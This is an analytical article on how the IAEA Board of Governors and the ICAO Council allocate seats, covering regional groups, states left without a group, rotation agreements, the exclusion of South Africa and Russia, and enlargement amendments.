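Diplomats call a member state "arealess" if no group has accepted it. Such a state pays its dues and votes in the General Conference, but it cannot win an elected seat on the Board. In theory, the Board could still designate an arealess state that ranked among the world's ten most advanced states, because the rule on those states does not mention areas. An arealess state cannot take one of the extra places for area leaders, because it belongs to no area.

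The African and Latin American groups admit every IAEA member state in their regions, so no country there is left without a group. Kazakhstan praised both groups for this in the General Conference debate recorded in the IAEA's *Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2023). It had asked the chairs of all eight groups who their members were, and used the answers to compile the first list of "arealess" states, which belong to no group. The list named seventeen states, nearly a tenth of the agency's membership.

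Groups have a practical reason to refuse applicants. As South Korea explained in the same debate, each member's chance of a seat falls if a group admits more states while the Board stays the same size. In the Far East group, China and Japan have designated seats, which used to leave South Korea, the Philippines, Vietnam and Mongolia to share one guaranteed elected seat. If the four took equal turns, each would serve two years in every eight. Cambodia and Kazakhstan have since joined, so equal turns would now give each state two years in every twelve, leaving aside the seat that the Far East shares with other areas.

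### Kazakhstan's thirty-year wait

Kazakhstan joined the IAEA in February 1994, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. It mines roughly 40 per cent of the world's uranium, far more than any other country. Belgium argued in 1956 that producers had a right to seats. By that argument, Kazakhstan would have the strongest claim of any member.

The Board has never designated Kazakhstan. The country has no working nuclear power station, so it would have trouble showing that it belonged among the world's top ten. Joining the Far East group would not have given it the seat for the area's leader either, because China and Japan are clearly ahead of it. It therefore needed an elected seat, which required belonging to a regional group.

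Kazakhstan began seeking admission to the Far East group in 2009. Its own account, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025), lists written support from China, Japan, Mongolia and Vietnam. The Philippines also expressed support in 2021, but nothing followed. South Korea signed joint statements backing the application in 2021 and 2024, the second time on condition that admission did not affect its "status" on the Board. That condition would be hard to meet, since any new member lengthens the queue for the elected seat. Kazakhstan accused South Korea of failing to keep its promises, and noted that it had supported South Korea's election as president of the 2024 General Conference.

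Kazakhstan submitted a formal application in May 2024. Four months later the group's chair replied that the evaluation was continuing, and by June 2025 Kazakhstan had heard nothing more. It then announced that it reserved the right to nominate itself for the Board.

Just before the General Conference that September, Kazakhstan entered the race against the Philippines for the Far East's elected seat. This put the other governments in an awkward position. If Kazakhstan had won, the conference would have had to decide whether a state that belonged to no area could take a seat, and a loss would have been a public rejection of a state whose complaint most members had supported two years earlier.

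Diplomats negotiated a solution, partly on the floor of the plenary hall. The Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting. Mayhew reports that Kazakhstan apparently asked for a separate decision on each country, possibly so that nobody could block its admission without objecting to Kazakhstan specifically.

Kazakhstan's admission to the IAEA's Far East group was announced at the Board meeting on 21 November 2025, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Gains Seat in IAEA’s Far East Regional Group*. Kyrgyzstan does not seem to have been admitted, as it is missing from the list of the group's eight members in DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan has joined the IAEA’s “Far East” regional group*.

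The threat of an election had achieved more than sixteen years of requests, but Kazakhstan still has no seat on the Board. The Far East's own elected seat next comes up in 2027. To win it, Kazakhstan will need either the group's agreement that its turn has come or enough votes to beat the group's candidate.

### Israel and the Arab states

Israel's difficulty comes from the Arab members' refusal to have it in its natural area, the Middle East and South Asia, and has little to do with queues. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on their behalf that they could accept "any solution" to the question of Board seats that did not place Israel in the area before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". They also wanted each area to keep the right to decide who could join.

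Israel had tried to establish the opposite principle in 1995, when it submitted a draft resolution on the composition of the regional groups, but the General Conference did not adopt it. A year later the conference's president read out an agreed statement that sovereign equality required every member state to belong to an area. The statement did not mention Israel, but Iran and Pakistan objected that it was effectively the same as the Israeli draft.

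Morocco defended the president's statement, under which every member of the agency has a right to a place in a group. But the African group had excluded South Africa under apartheid and welcomed it back afterwards, and Morocco called this "a fine example" for Israel to follow in its relations with its neighbours. The comparison implies that a state earns its place by its conduct. The statement did not change how groups admit members, so the Arab states could keep Israel out.

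The Western European group is the obvious alternative for Israel, which already sits with the Western states in the UN's regional groups. Joining it would avoid a confrontation with the Arab members, but the group has not admitted Israel either.

### The 2023 resolution and the twelve states still outside

Kazakhstan's draft resolution of September 2023 had 53 co-sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU countries. Iran proposed three amendments, arguing that groups should consider each application separately instead of accepting or rejecting a list as a whole. The list included Israel, which probably explains much of Iran's concern. No amendment won more than three votes.

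The General Conference then adopted the resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Syria voted against it, saying that it would not give states without an area the equality they wanted. Pakistan abstained. Both argued that the solution was the 1999 amendment to the Statute, which would require a complete list of states by area. India replied that groups could admit states without waiting for the amendment, as the Middle East and South Asia group had done with Oman in 2010.

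The size of the majority made little practical difference, because the resolution only encouraged groups to show "appropriate flexibility". The resolution also welcomed a new Group of Friends of Arealess States, which later produced two compromise proposals.

The first proposal, from November 2024, would have penalized a regional group that left a membership application unanswered. The group would have given up its nomination for one elected seat, one time only, so that a state without an area could take the seat. The applicant would still not have joined the group. The penalty would have given groups a reason to answer, but they would have had to agree to it.

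The second proposal assigned each of the seventeen states to an area. Israel would have joined Western Europe, and seven states, most of them Pacific islands, would have joined South East Asia and the Pacific, which has one elected seat of its own. The proposal also split the five Central Asian countries among three areas, placing Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan in Eastern Europe, Kyrgyzstan in the Far East, and Tajikistan and Turkmenistan in the Middle East and South Asia. Geography alone can hardly explain that division, and Kazakhstan had applied to a different group. Neither proposal attracted much support.

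Some groups have admitted new members one at a time. Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal have joined groups since 2023, according to the Kazakh news site El.kz. Twelve states still belonged to no group in September 2026: Fiji, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tajikistan, Tonga, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Vanuatu. Uzbekistan is a significant uranium producer. In *Restoration of Sovereign Equality in the IAEA*, South Africa's ambassador, Rapulane Molekane, called the exclusion of such "homeless states" "both unjust and irrational".

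### ICAO's geographic ballot

No ICAO member can be left without an area, because the Chicago Convention does not name the geographic areas that Part Three is meant to represent or give any of them a fixed number of seats. A state can stand for election without its neighbours' approval, and the whole Assembly votes.

Part Three has grown much faster than the ballot for leading air states. It filled six of the Council's 21 seats in 1947 (29 per cent) and fills 18 of 40 after the November 2026 election (45 per cent). The Council had recommended filling all four new seats in Part Three, but said this did not settle how the Assembly should divide the 40 seats in 2028. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica.

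An open ballot does not guarantee every region a seat. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) gives the full membership, which includes nine African states but none from the Pacific islands or the former Soviet Union, including Central Asia. Except for Russia, these states seem to be absent mainly because they do not stand. ICAO's tables of candidates from 1947 to 2025 include only one Central Asian country, Uzbekistan in 2001, and no Pacific island states. A permanent delegation in Montréal is expensive, and a small state with few neighbours on the Council may doubt that it can win.

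### Taking turns

Small states often deal with both problems through rotation agreements, in which neighbours share a seat and support one candidate at a time. ICAO mentions these agreements in its documents but does not reproduce them, though several patterns are easy to see in the candidate lists. The Nordic countries and the Colombia-Venezuela pair use Part Two, the ballot for providers of air navigation facilities, while the other two groups in this table use Part Three.

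| Election | Nordic countries | Southern South America | Central America | Colombia and Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Sweden | Paraguay | Costa Rica | Venezuela |
| 2004 | Finland | Chile | Honduras | Colombia |
| 2007 | Iceland | Uruguay | El Salvador | Venezuela |
| 2010 | Denmark | Paraguay | Guatemala | Colombia |
| 2013 | Norway | Bolivia, Chile | Nicaragua | Venezuela |
| 2016 | Sweden | Uruguay | Panama | Colombia |
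| 2019 | Finland | Paraguay | Costa Rica | Colombia |
| 2022 | Iceland | Bolivia, Chile | El Salvador | Venezuela |
| 2025 | Denmark | Uruguay | Belize | Colombia |

The Nordic order has not changed since 1980: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland, then Denmark again. Each country stands once every fifteen years, almost exactly as often as it would serve if all 193 members took equal turns on a Council of 40. Central America has put forward a single candidate in Part Three at every regular election since 1959, and never the same country twice in a row. Its members follow a less strict order, and they wait longer on average because seven countries share the candidacy.

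Rotation gives a small state a predictable turn and saves it from running against its neighbours. However, the state's representatives leave just as they have learned the work, although officials from the other countries in the rotation can join the delegation during its term. Larger states in Part Three tend not to rotate. South Korea has stood for election in Part Three at every regular election since 2001, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have done so since 2007.

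These arrangements last only as long as the neighbours keep to them. Colombia and Venezuela alternated on the ICAO Council from 1989 until 2016, but in 2019 Colombia, which no longer recognised Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, stood for a second time in a row. Venezuela returned in 2022 and Colombia in 2025. ICAO's rules would have allowed Venezuela to stand in 2019 without anyone's permission, whereas at the IAEA a regional group in a similar quarrel could refuse to nominate one of its members.

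## When a qualified state is refused a seat

In 1977 the IAEA Board took a designated seat away from South Africa, which had the most advanced nuclear industry in Africa. In 2022 the ICAO Assembly voted Russia off the Council, although Russia has the world's largest territory and its airlines carry about 100 million passengers a year. Neither state had fallen behind technically when it lost its seat, but both had become unacceptable to many other governments. Those governments found it easier to act on their objections in some bodies than in others, and Russia has kept its designated seat at the IAEA throughout its war in Ukraine.

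### How Egypt replaced South Africa

South Africa had been on the IAEA Board since 1957. In 1974 the UN General Assembly barred it from that year's session because of apartheid, but the Board kept designating it. In September 1975, 24 states, including Egypt, India, Nigeria and Yugoslavia, protested in a declaration that the IAEA circulated as *A Communication from the Alternate to the Delegate* (1975). They said that South Africa had repeatedly violated the UN Charter and that the Board's choice contradicted the General Assembly's decision. They also claimed that other African countries met the criteria in Article VI.A.1.

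This technical claim was weak, since the article requires the single most advanced state in the area and the declaration neither named the other countries nor gave any figures. The claim was still useful because it suggested how the Board could drop South Africa without openly departing from the Statute.

The signatories accepted the designation for the current year but asked the Board not to repeat it. The Board designated South Africa again in 1976. That September the General Conference adopted a resolution, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), asking the Board to review the matter. The Conference left out the technical claim. It said that the apartheid government could not represent Africa's "legitimate interests and aspirations", and that South Africa had no peaceful nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. Article VI.A.1 does not contain this test, though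 it would be a sensible one for a regional spokesman.

South Africa replied the same day, in *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976), that the Board's mandate was "absolutely clear". It argued that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, the production of source materials and location, and that no conference resolution could change that. It warned that the agency could ignore its Statute "only at the risk of its own destruction". South Africa had the better case on the wording of the article.

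In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member state in Africa. The agency's account, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984), covers the decision in one sentence and gives neither the number of votes nor the Board's reasons. A simple majority was enough, which meant 18 of the 34 members if all of them voted.

It is hard to believe that Egypt was ahead of South Africa in nuclear technology. South Africa was one of the world's main uranium producers. It had run a pilot enrichment plant since 1971 and a 20-megawatt research reactor since 1965, and it had ordered two large power reactors from France. Egypt had a small Soviet-built research reactor.

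Other governments were more open about the motive. Sudan's delegate said in 1979 that the Board had removed South Africa because that country had taken sides against all of Africa and was not fit to represent the continent. Zaire's delegate welcomed the change at the 1977 General Conference, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). He argued that the Board had once needed a balance between East and West but now needed one between rich and poor countries.

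Africa still had six seats on the Board after Egypt replaced South Africa, which no longer had one. Egypt was already an elected member, so its promotion left an elected seat empty. The General Conference elected Senegal to fill it, with 75 of the 76 valid votes.

### Rejected credentials and a return

South Africa was still a member of the agency and could attend the General Conference. At the conference in New Delhi in December 1979, Nigeria proposed rejecting the South African delegation's credentials, the documents that authorise delegates to act for their government. A conference committee backed the proposal by seven votes to six, with one abstention. The full conference then adopted it by 49 votes to 24, with nine abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980).

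Western states objected that a check of credentials should establish only whether the papers were in order. Finland went further, saying that rejection amounted to suspending South Africa's rights as a member, which the Statute allows only under Article XIX. That article requires persistent violation of the Statute or of an agreement under it, a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority in the General Conference. Nigeria's side won 49 of the 73 votes cast for and against, just enough for a two-thirds majority, but it had no recommendation from the Board.

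Of the eleven other states that held designated seats alongside South Africa in 1973, eight voted against rejecting its credentials in the 1979 roll call, Brazil abstained, and only India and the Soviet Union voted in favour. If the Board's designated members had divided in a similar way in 1977, Egypt must have owed its seat mostly to the votes of elected members.

The rejection applied to one session, but as of 1984 South Africa had not tried to attend another. It stopped making voluntary contributions to technical assistance after 1979, and at the end of 1983 it owed the agency $682,115 in regular dues. In 1981 the Board excluded South Africa from a committee on nuclear supply. South African experts still attended some technical meetings, and the agency still inspected the research reactor and the new power station.

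After apartheid ended in 1994, South Africa rejoined the African group and later returned to the designated seat. In October 2016 it became chair of the Board for the first time since 1959, as SAnews' *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (2016) reported. South Africa had been ahead of Egypt throughout, but the Board reached opposite decisions under the same wording, depending on who governed South Africa.

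### Russia's seat at the IAEA

Russia has kept its designated seat despite its invasion of Ukraine. When the Board designated members for 2026–27, the EU called it "unacceptable" that a designated member was violating another member's sovereignty, while acknowledging that the decision was based on Article VI.A.1. It argued that the Statute imposes obligations as well as granting privileges, and that designated members have a particular duty to respect the UN Charter, but it did not ask the Board to choose another state. Eleven other states, including Ukraine and the United Kingdom, supported the EU's statement.

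The European position has been fairly consistent. In 1979 Ireland, speaking for the European Community, condemned apartheid but said it had no bearing on whether South Africa's credentials were valid. Moscow's position has changed more. The Soviet Union voted to reject the credentials, despite the objection that a technical organisation should not exclude a member for political reasons. Russia now makes much the same objection on its own behalf at ICAO.

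### Russia's defeats at ICAO

On 1 October 2022 the usual eleven states stood for the eleven places in Part One of the ICAO Council election, the ballot for states of chief importance in air transport. Ten of them received between 144 votes (Canada) and 158 (Brazil), ch-aviation reported. Russia received 80, short of the 86 it needed. On 27 September 2025 it fell short again, with 87 votes when it needed 93, according to *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025), a Reuters report in The Herald.

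A candidate needs a majority of the states voting, so these thresholds also show roughly how many states took part.

| Election | Votes for Russia | Votes needed | States voting | Russia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 | 86 | 170 or 171 | 47% |
| 2025 | 87 | 93 | 184 or 185 | 47% |

Russia's transport ministry said after the second defeat that its support was growing among the BRICS countries and in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. Russia won 87 votes in 2025, seven more than in 2022 and enough to have won a seat that year. But about fourteen more states voted in 2025, so its share of the vote hardly changed.

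ch-aviation called the 2022 result the first time that a country had been voted off the Council. That is not quite right, since sitting members such as the Netherlands in 1974 had already lost elections. But no Part One candidate had ever lost when there were only as many candidates as places.

ICAO's election rules call for another ballot when places remain unfilled, but the Assembly refused when Russia asked for one after each of its defeats. In 2022 the French representative said that in national elections, "if we don't like the result, we don't ask for another vote", NDTV reported. Russia would have been the only candidate in another ballot that year and would have needed six more votes.

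The Assembly avoided another ballot by moving the one unfilled Part One place to Part Three, the geographic ballot, which reduced Part One from eleven places to ten. The ICAO paper for the November 2026 election says that this decision was exceptional and would not set a precedent, but the Assembly did the same in 2025.

States standing in Part Three had an obvious reason to favour the move. In 2022, fourteen candidates stood for what would have been thirteen places, and the extra place meant that all of them won. In 2025, fourteen candidates stood besides Russia, and all fourteen won.

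In 2022 Russia did not go on to stand in Part Two or Part Three. In 2025, after losing in Part One, it stood in both. Thirteen candidates stood for twelve places in Part Two and fifteen for fourteen in Part Three, and Russia was the only one not elected each time. Thome lists the forty members of the Council that took shape in November 2026, and Russia is not among them. Russia's next regular chance to win a seat is the 2028 election.

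### The MH17 ruling and Russia's response

Russia remains a member of ICAO, and much of its business there since 2022 has concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022, six months before Russia lost its seat. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. In May 2025 the Council ruled that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

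A seat would not have given Russia a vote on the case, because the Convention bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties. The same rule barred Australia, which was on the Council, from voting. With a seat, Russia would still have had a delegation in the room and colleagues to lobby.

Russia appealed the ICAO Council's ruling on MH17 to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The foreign ministry called the ruling politically motivated and legally unfounded and said it would seek to have it completely annulled, according to RuNews24.ru's *Россия дала бой Совету ИКАО* (2026). In November 2026 Russia said its case would show that the investigators and courts that had blamed it were biased, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

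Under the Convention, the appeal also keeps the Council's ruling from taking effect while it is pending. The Convention also requires the Assembly to suspend the voting power of a state found in default in such a dispute. If the court upholds the ruling and Russia does not comply, Russia could lose its vote in the Assembly as well.

Russia still asks ICAO for help, which suggests it has not given up on the organisation. In September 2026 it urgently asked the Secretary General to condemn Ukrainian warnings that Russian airspace was unsafe, according to Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации*. Ukraine had asked ICAO to help stop all civil flights over Russia, citing the growing number of Ukrainian drones there.

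### Why the outcomes differ

| | South Africa at the IAEA, 1977 | Russia at the IAEA, 2026 | Russia at ICAO, 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of 34 | Board of 35 | All member states that vote |
| Majority | Of those voting yes or no | Of those voting yes or no | Of all states submitting a ballot |
| Secret ballot | Not normally | Not normally | Always |
| Replacement | Egypt, from the same area | Ukraine would be the obvious candidate from the same area | None needed; the place moved to another ballot |
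| Wording | The most advanced state in Africa | The world's ten most advanced states | "Adequate representation" of a category |
| Result | Lost the seat | Kept the seat | Lost twice |

The wording of the rules explains part of the difference. ICAO's voters could leave Russia out without making any claim about Russian aviation. The IAEA Board can drop Russia only by declaring that it is not among the ten most advanced nuclear states. That would be absurd, because Russia builds more nuclear power stations abroad than any other country and carries out every stage of the fuel cycle.

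But the Board made a doubtful declaration about Egypt in 1977 under almost the same text. It was easier then because South Africa held a regional place, so the Board only had to compare two African states, and most governments outside the West wanted Egypt to win. Russia almost certainly qualifies through the worldwide list. If the Board gave Russia's place to South Korea, for example, the ten would include no Eastern European state. The Board would then have to add the most advanced state in Eastern Europe and pass over Russia a second time. It could avoid this by naming Ukraine, which has fifteen power reactors, as one of the world's ten. That would be openly hostile to Russia, whereas few governments had much to fear from offending South Africa in 1977.

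Members' reluctance to remove Russia was probably a bigger obstacle than the number of votes required. In March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 for a resolution deploring the invasion, and eighteen votes would be enough to drop a designated member if every member voted. But some governments that are willing to condemn Russia would not vote to remove it. The other designated members also have reason to be cautious, because if the Board dropped one leading nuclear state for its conduct, the United States or China might be next.

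At ICAO the whole membership decides, and the leading air powers have only a handful of the votes. The ballot is secret, so a state that depends on Russian trade or arms can vote against Russia without admitting it, and Russia can't check whether states that promised their votes kept their word. An open vote from the same year suggests that secrecy did not determine the result. In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The 93 were 53 per cent of the states taking part, about the same as the share that did not vote for Russia at ICAO that October.

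The treatment of undecided states probably mattered more. At ICAO, an unmarked name counts against a candidate, so a state needs active support from half the voters to be elected. Abstentions on the IAEA Board do not count, so a state can be designated even if many members abstain.

### Should conduct cost a state its seat?

Those who want to exclude a state usually argue that it has broken the rules the body exists to uphold. Before the 2022 vote, the EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, said that a state in clear breach of the Chicago Convention could not sit on the Council "that should act as its guardian". Russia had registered leased foreign aircraft that were still registered abroad, which the Convention forbids. By 2025 governments were also accusing Russia of jamming satellite navigation, which Russia denies.

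This argument fits Russia at ICAO better than South Africa at the IAEA. Apartheid violated the UN Charter but had little to do with nuclear energy. To connect the two, the 1975 declaration cited an article that requires the agency to act in line with UN principles, but that article does not say who may sit on the Board. Egypt's objection in 1979 was more closely tied to the agency's work. It said that South Africa wanted nuclear weapons, in conflict with the agency's purpose. In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, confirmed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

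An election is a poor way to establish that a state has broken a rule, because voters do not hear evidence or give reasons. Russia's share of the vote was the same in 2025, after the Council's MH17 decision, as in 2022, when there was no formal ruling against it. Most governments had apparently made up their minds about the war, and the legal finding did little to sway them.

Opponents of exclusion reply that a technical body most needs cooperation from the states its members would most like to punish. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, made this case before the 1979 vote. He asked delegates to bear in mind that his inspectors already had access to South Africa's research reactor and would soon inspect two power reactors, that he was discussing safeguards for a planned enrichment plant, and that he hoped South Africa might join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan answered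 that it would be "acquiescence in blackmail" to treat South Africa more gently for fear of losing its cooperation.

Later events give Eklund only limited support. The talks on the new enrichment plant stopped in 1980 and did not resume until 1984. However, South Africa had already kept inspectors out of its most important installation, the pilot enrichment plant that produced the uranium for its bombs, for six years while it sat on the Board. It joined the treaty in 1991, as apartheid was ending and well before it recovered its seat.

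The case for keeping Russia on the IAEA Board today is stronger. Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, Europe's largest, where the agency has had staff since September 2022. The staff can stay only with Russia's consent. Removing Russia might put that access at risk, and the practical gain would be that Russia lost one vote out of 35.

ICAO has less to lose, because Russia is still bound by the Convention and needs common standards for its own international flights. Losing the seat has kept Russia from voting on aviation standards, but it does not seem to have made Russia follow them. *Russia blocked from ICAO Council* (2025), published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications, reports that Lithuania and thirteen other EU countries wrote to the European Commission in June 2025, nearly three years after Russia's first defeat, as satellite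 interference around the Baltic Sea became more frequent.

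## Changing the formula when power shifts

Governments have usually responded to changes in nuclear or aviation power by adding seats, although the IAEA Board dropped South Africa and the ICAO Assembly voted out Russia. Since 1961, governments have agreed on nine enlargements, four at the IAEA and five at ICAO. All have taken effect except the IAEA's latest, adopted in 1999.

| Body | Seats | Adopted | In force | Delay | Seats added |
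|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 21 to 27 | June 1961 | July 1962 | 1 year 1 month | 1 in Part One, 2 in Part Two, 3 in Part Three |
| IAEA | 23 to 25 | Autumn 1961 | 31 January 1963 | 1 year 4 months | 2 elected |
| IAEA | 25 to 34 | Autumn 1970 | 1 June 1973 | 2 years 8 months | 10 elected (and 1 fewer designated) |
| ICAO | 27 to 30 | 12 March 1971 | 16 January 1973 | 1 year 10 months | 1 in each part |
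| ICAO | 30 to 33 | 16 October 1974 | 15 February 1980 | 5 years 4 months | 1 in Part Two, 2 in Part Three |
| IAEA | 34 to 35 | Autumn 1984 | 28 December 1989 | 5 years 3 months | 1 designated |
| ICAO | 33 to 36 | October 1990 | 28 November 2002 | 12 years 1 month | 2 in Part Two and 1 in Part Three at first; 1 in each part from 2004 |
| IAEA | 35 to 43 | 1 October 1999 | Not in force | More than 27 years | 5 designated, 3 elected |
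| ICAO | 36 to 40 | 6 October 2016 | 12 June 2026 | 9 years 8 months | 4 in Part Three |

The effective dates of the IAEA's amendments come from its Statute. Mayhew gives slightly later dates for two of the amendments, February 1963 and 1990. The 2016 date is when governments signed the protocol, according to ICAO's *Assembly 43rd Session (Extraordinary)* (2026).

In the early 1960s, ratifying an amendment took little more than a year at both the IAEA and ICAO, but ICAO's last two enlargements each took about a decade. Both organisations now have far more members. Each member has its own procedure for approving a treaty change, often including a vote in parliament, and few governments have much reason to hurry.

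### Two-thirds of a growing membership

To amend the IAEA Statute, the General Conference must first consider the Board's observations and then approve the amendment by two-thirds of the states voting. Two-thirds of all member states must then formally accept it. The agency calculates the number of acceptances needed from its current membership, so the number rises as states join. By Mayhew's count, it went from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025.

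The 1999 amendment had 68 acceptances in 2025, 52 fewer than it needed. The number needed rises by two for every three new members. Between 2007 and 2025 it rose by an average of four every three years, while only one state a year has accepted the amendment since 2017, so at those rates the shortfall will grow.

The number of acceptances the amendment needs can't keep rising forever, because most of the world's states already belong to the agency. If all 195 or so joined, the amendment would need 130 acceptances. At one new acceptance a year, reaching that number would take another 62 years.

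ICAO's Assembly sets the number of ratifications an amendment needs when it adopts the amendment. Under the Chicago Convention, this number must be at least two-thirds of the membership at the time, and it does not change afterwards. The 1990 enlargement of the Council needed 108 ratifications, according to ICAO. ICAO received the 108th in 2002, when it had about 188 members. The IAEA's method, which requires two-thirds of current members, would have required 126. The 2016 enlargement needed 128 ratifications. Ecuador supplied the last one, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states*.

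Fixing the number of required acceptances at adoption would have helped the IAEA's 1999 amendment, but not enough to bring it into force. The agency had about 130 members at the time, and two-thirds of them would be 87, which is 19 more than have accepted the amendment.

### How West Germany and Italy gained designated seats

The IAEA's first enlargement added elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. The second also changed which states held designated seats. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, led to pressure for this second change because it required states without nuclear weapons to accept much wider inspections. Those states wanted more say over the organisation that would inspect them. They met in Geneva that summer and recommended including more developing countries on the Board, and the General Conference then asked the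 Board to review Article VI of the IAEA Statute.

A committee of the whole Board began the review in 1969. Singapore later compared the article to "a hornets' nest" and wanted a flexible formula so that governments would seldom have to touch it again. By February 1970 the committee had eight proposals, including one from the United Arab Republic (Egypt) for a Board of 31 with four seats for the nuclear-weapon states other than China.

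The main contest was between a plan based on Italy's and one from the Soviet Union. The Italian-based plan raised the number of places for the world's most advanced states from five to nine. The Soviet Union proposed keeping five such places on a Board of 31, arguing that developing countries would have more weight on a smaller Board. Czechoslovakia objected that the Italian-based plan gave Western Europe too many of the "permanent seats".

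The Board could not agree, so it sent five texts to the General Conference without recommending any of them. There, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to reduce the nine places to seven and to turn two of Western Europe's new designated seats into elected ones. The conference approved the plan based on Italy's by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

The Soviet allies had correctly identified who would benefit. West Germany, Italy and Brazil were designated in 1973 but not in 1963. Brazil had swapped places with Argentina, so the new holders were West Germany and Italy.

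The amendment also abolished the three seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance. This is the only time the IAEA has abolished a category of seat. The states concerned lost little, because they had been taking turns and none lost a continuous place. With ten more elected seats, most governments could also expect to sit on the Board more often.

### Twenty-two years over elected seats

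African and Asian governments soon felt that they had gained too little from the 1970 bargain. Nigeria's governor calculated that Latin America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe had each gained two seats, while Africa had to share two with the Middle East and South Asia. In 1977 Nigeria and four other states proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia.

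Their figures, in a paper that the IAEA circulated that August, support the complaint. About 21 per cent of African members and 23 per cent of members from the Middle East and South Asia had seats. In the other areas, between 32 and 39 per cent of members had seats, except in North America, where both did. Five more seats would have raised the proportion of members with seats to about 33 per cent in Africa and 35 per cent in the Middle East and South Asia. Mexico was sympathetic, even though the plan would have cut Latin America's share of the Board from 17 per cent to 15.4 per cent.

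Nigeria had considered redistributing the existing 34 seats, but said experience showed "no region would be persuaded to give up a seat". Adding seats was therefore more realistic. A Board of 39 would still be smaller than the governing bodies of the International Labour Organization, with 56 members, or UNESCO, with 48.

The United Kingdom replied that other UN organisations had always ended up adding more seats than governments first proposed. It also saw a contradiction between the sponsors' demand for more seats, which suggested that many states wanted to serve, and their wish to lift the ban on immediate re-election, which suggested that states were happy to let the same few continue. This was a fair debating point, but it did not address the figures, and Nigeria had already explained that a region might sometimes want to keep a member with special nuclear interests.

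The sponsors had the better case on representation, but their opponents could block an amendment by withholding agreement, because successive chairmen looked for a formula that everyone could accept. Senegal reminded the General Conference in 1978 that it had adopted the 1970 amendment by a vote. But a vote would probably not have been enough, because an amendment needed 73 acceptances and the regions of Africa and of the Middle East and South Asia together had only 41 of the agency's 109 members.

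The Board and the General Conference then referred the question to each other almost every year. In 1980 the chairman counted four groups on the Board. Pakistan and its supporters wanted one more seat for each of the two areas, a larger group wanted the full five, others wanted to reconsider the whole article, and the rest were undecided. By 1981 the United States and Canada were saying openly that the Board did not need to grow. Pakistan warned that delay would lead to a bigger increase later and a Board of more than 40. In 1982 Nigeria called the annual deferrals a "vicious circle" and suggested redistributing the existing seats, which it had dismissed as unrealistic five years earlier.

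Pakistan's prediction came true quickly. Spain proposed a Board of 44 in 1985, and a group led by Italy proposed the same size in 1986. Both plans gave Africa eight seats of its own, up from five, but also raised Western Europe's designated seats from four to seven. Europe's middle-ranking nuclear states had in effect tied their own claims for more seats to Africa's. Zambia had already complained in 1983 that a simple imbalance had turned into "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole".

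The United States argued that a Board of 44 members would find it harder to reach consensus and might act like a legislature instead of an executive. The Italian group answered that a larger Board would be more open and would bring in more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons. Neither side changed its mind, and two working groups ended without an amendment.

The next serious attempt came in 1997, when the Board's chairman combined three disputes into one package. Canada formally proposed the part on size, which would have enlarged the Board to 41 members by adding four designated seats and two elected ones. The other parts were the guidelines for judging which states were most advanced and a list assigning every member state to an area. The chairman insisted that all three take effect together. Sudan, on behalf of the African group, and Morocco both proposed rival amendments, and the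 package failed.

### A seat for China without discussion

China joined the agency in January 1984. On 8 June, during this long dispute, the Board recommended adding a designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", Mayhew reports. The General Conference adopted the amendment that autumn, and China took a seat straight away, more than five years before the amendment came into force.

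The existing text probably made this possible, because the number of designated seats already depended on how many areas the most advanced states covered. In 1973 the nine most advanced states most likely covered five areas, which made twelve seats. The Board could make room for China among the nine by counting India as the leader of the Middle East and South Asia instead. The nine would then cover only four areas, which would raise the number of designated seats to thirteen without an amendment. When the number of places for the most advanced states later rose to ten, India could return to the worldwide list and the total would stay at thirteen.

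The elected seats have no such flexibility. The Statute fixes the number for each area, so African states could not have taken a fifth guaranteed elected seat while they waited for ratification.

China's seat was also easier to defend politically, because China was a nuclear-weapon state and a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and no sitting member had to leave. At the same meeting, Canada questioned whether it was proper to discuss elected seats again so soon after agreeing to a new designated one. This must have sounded strange to the African and Asian states, which had been asking for seven years.

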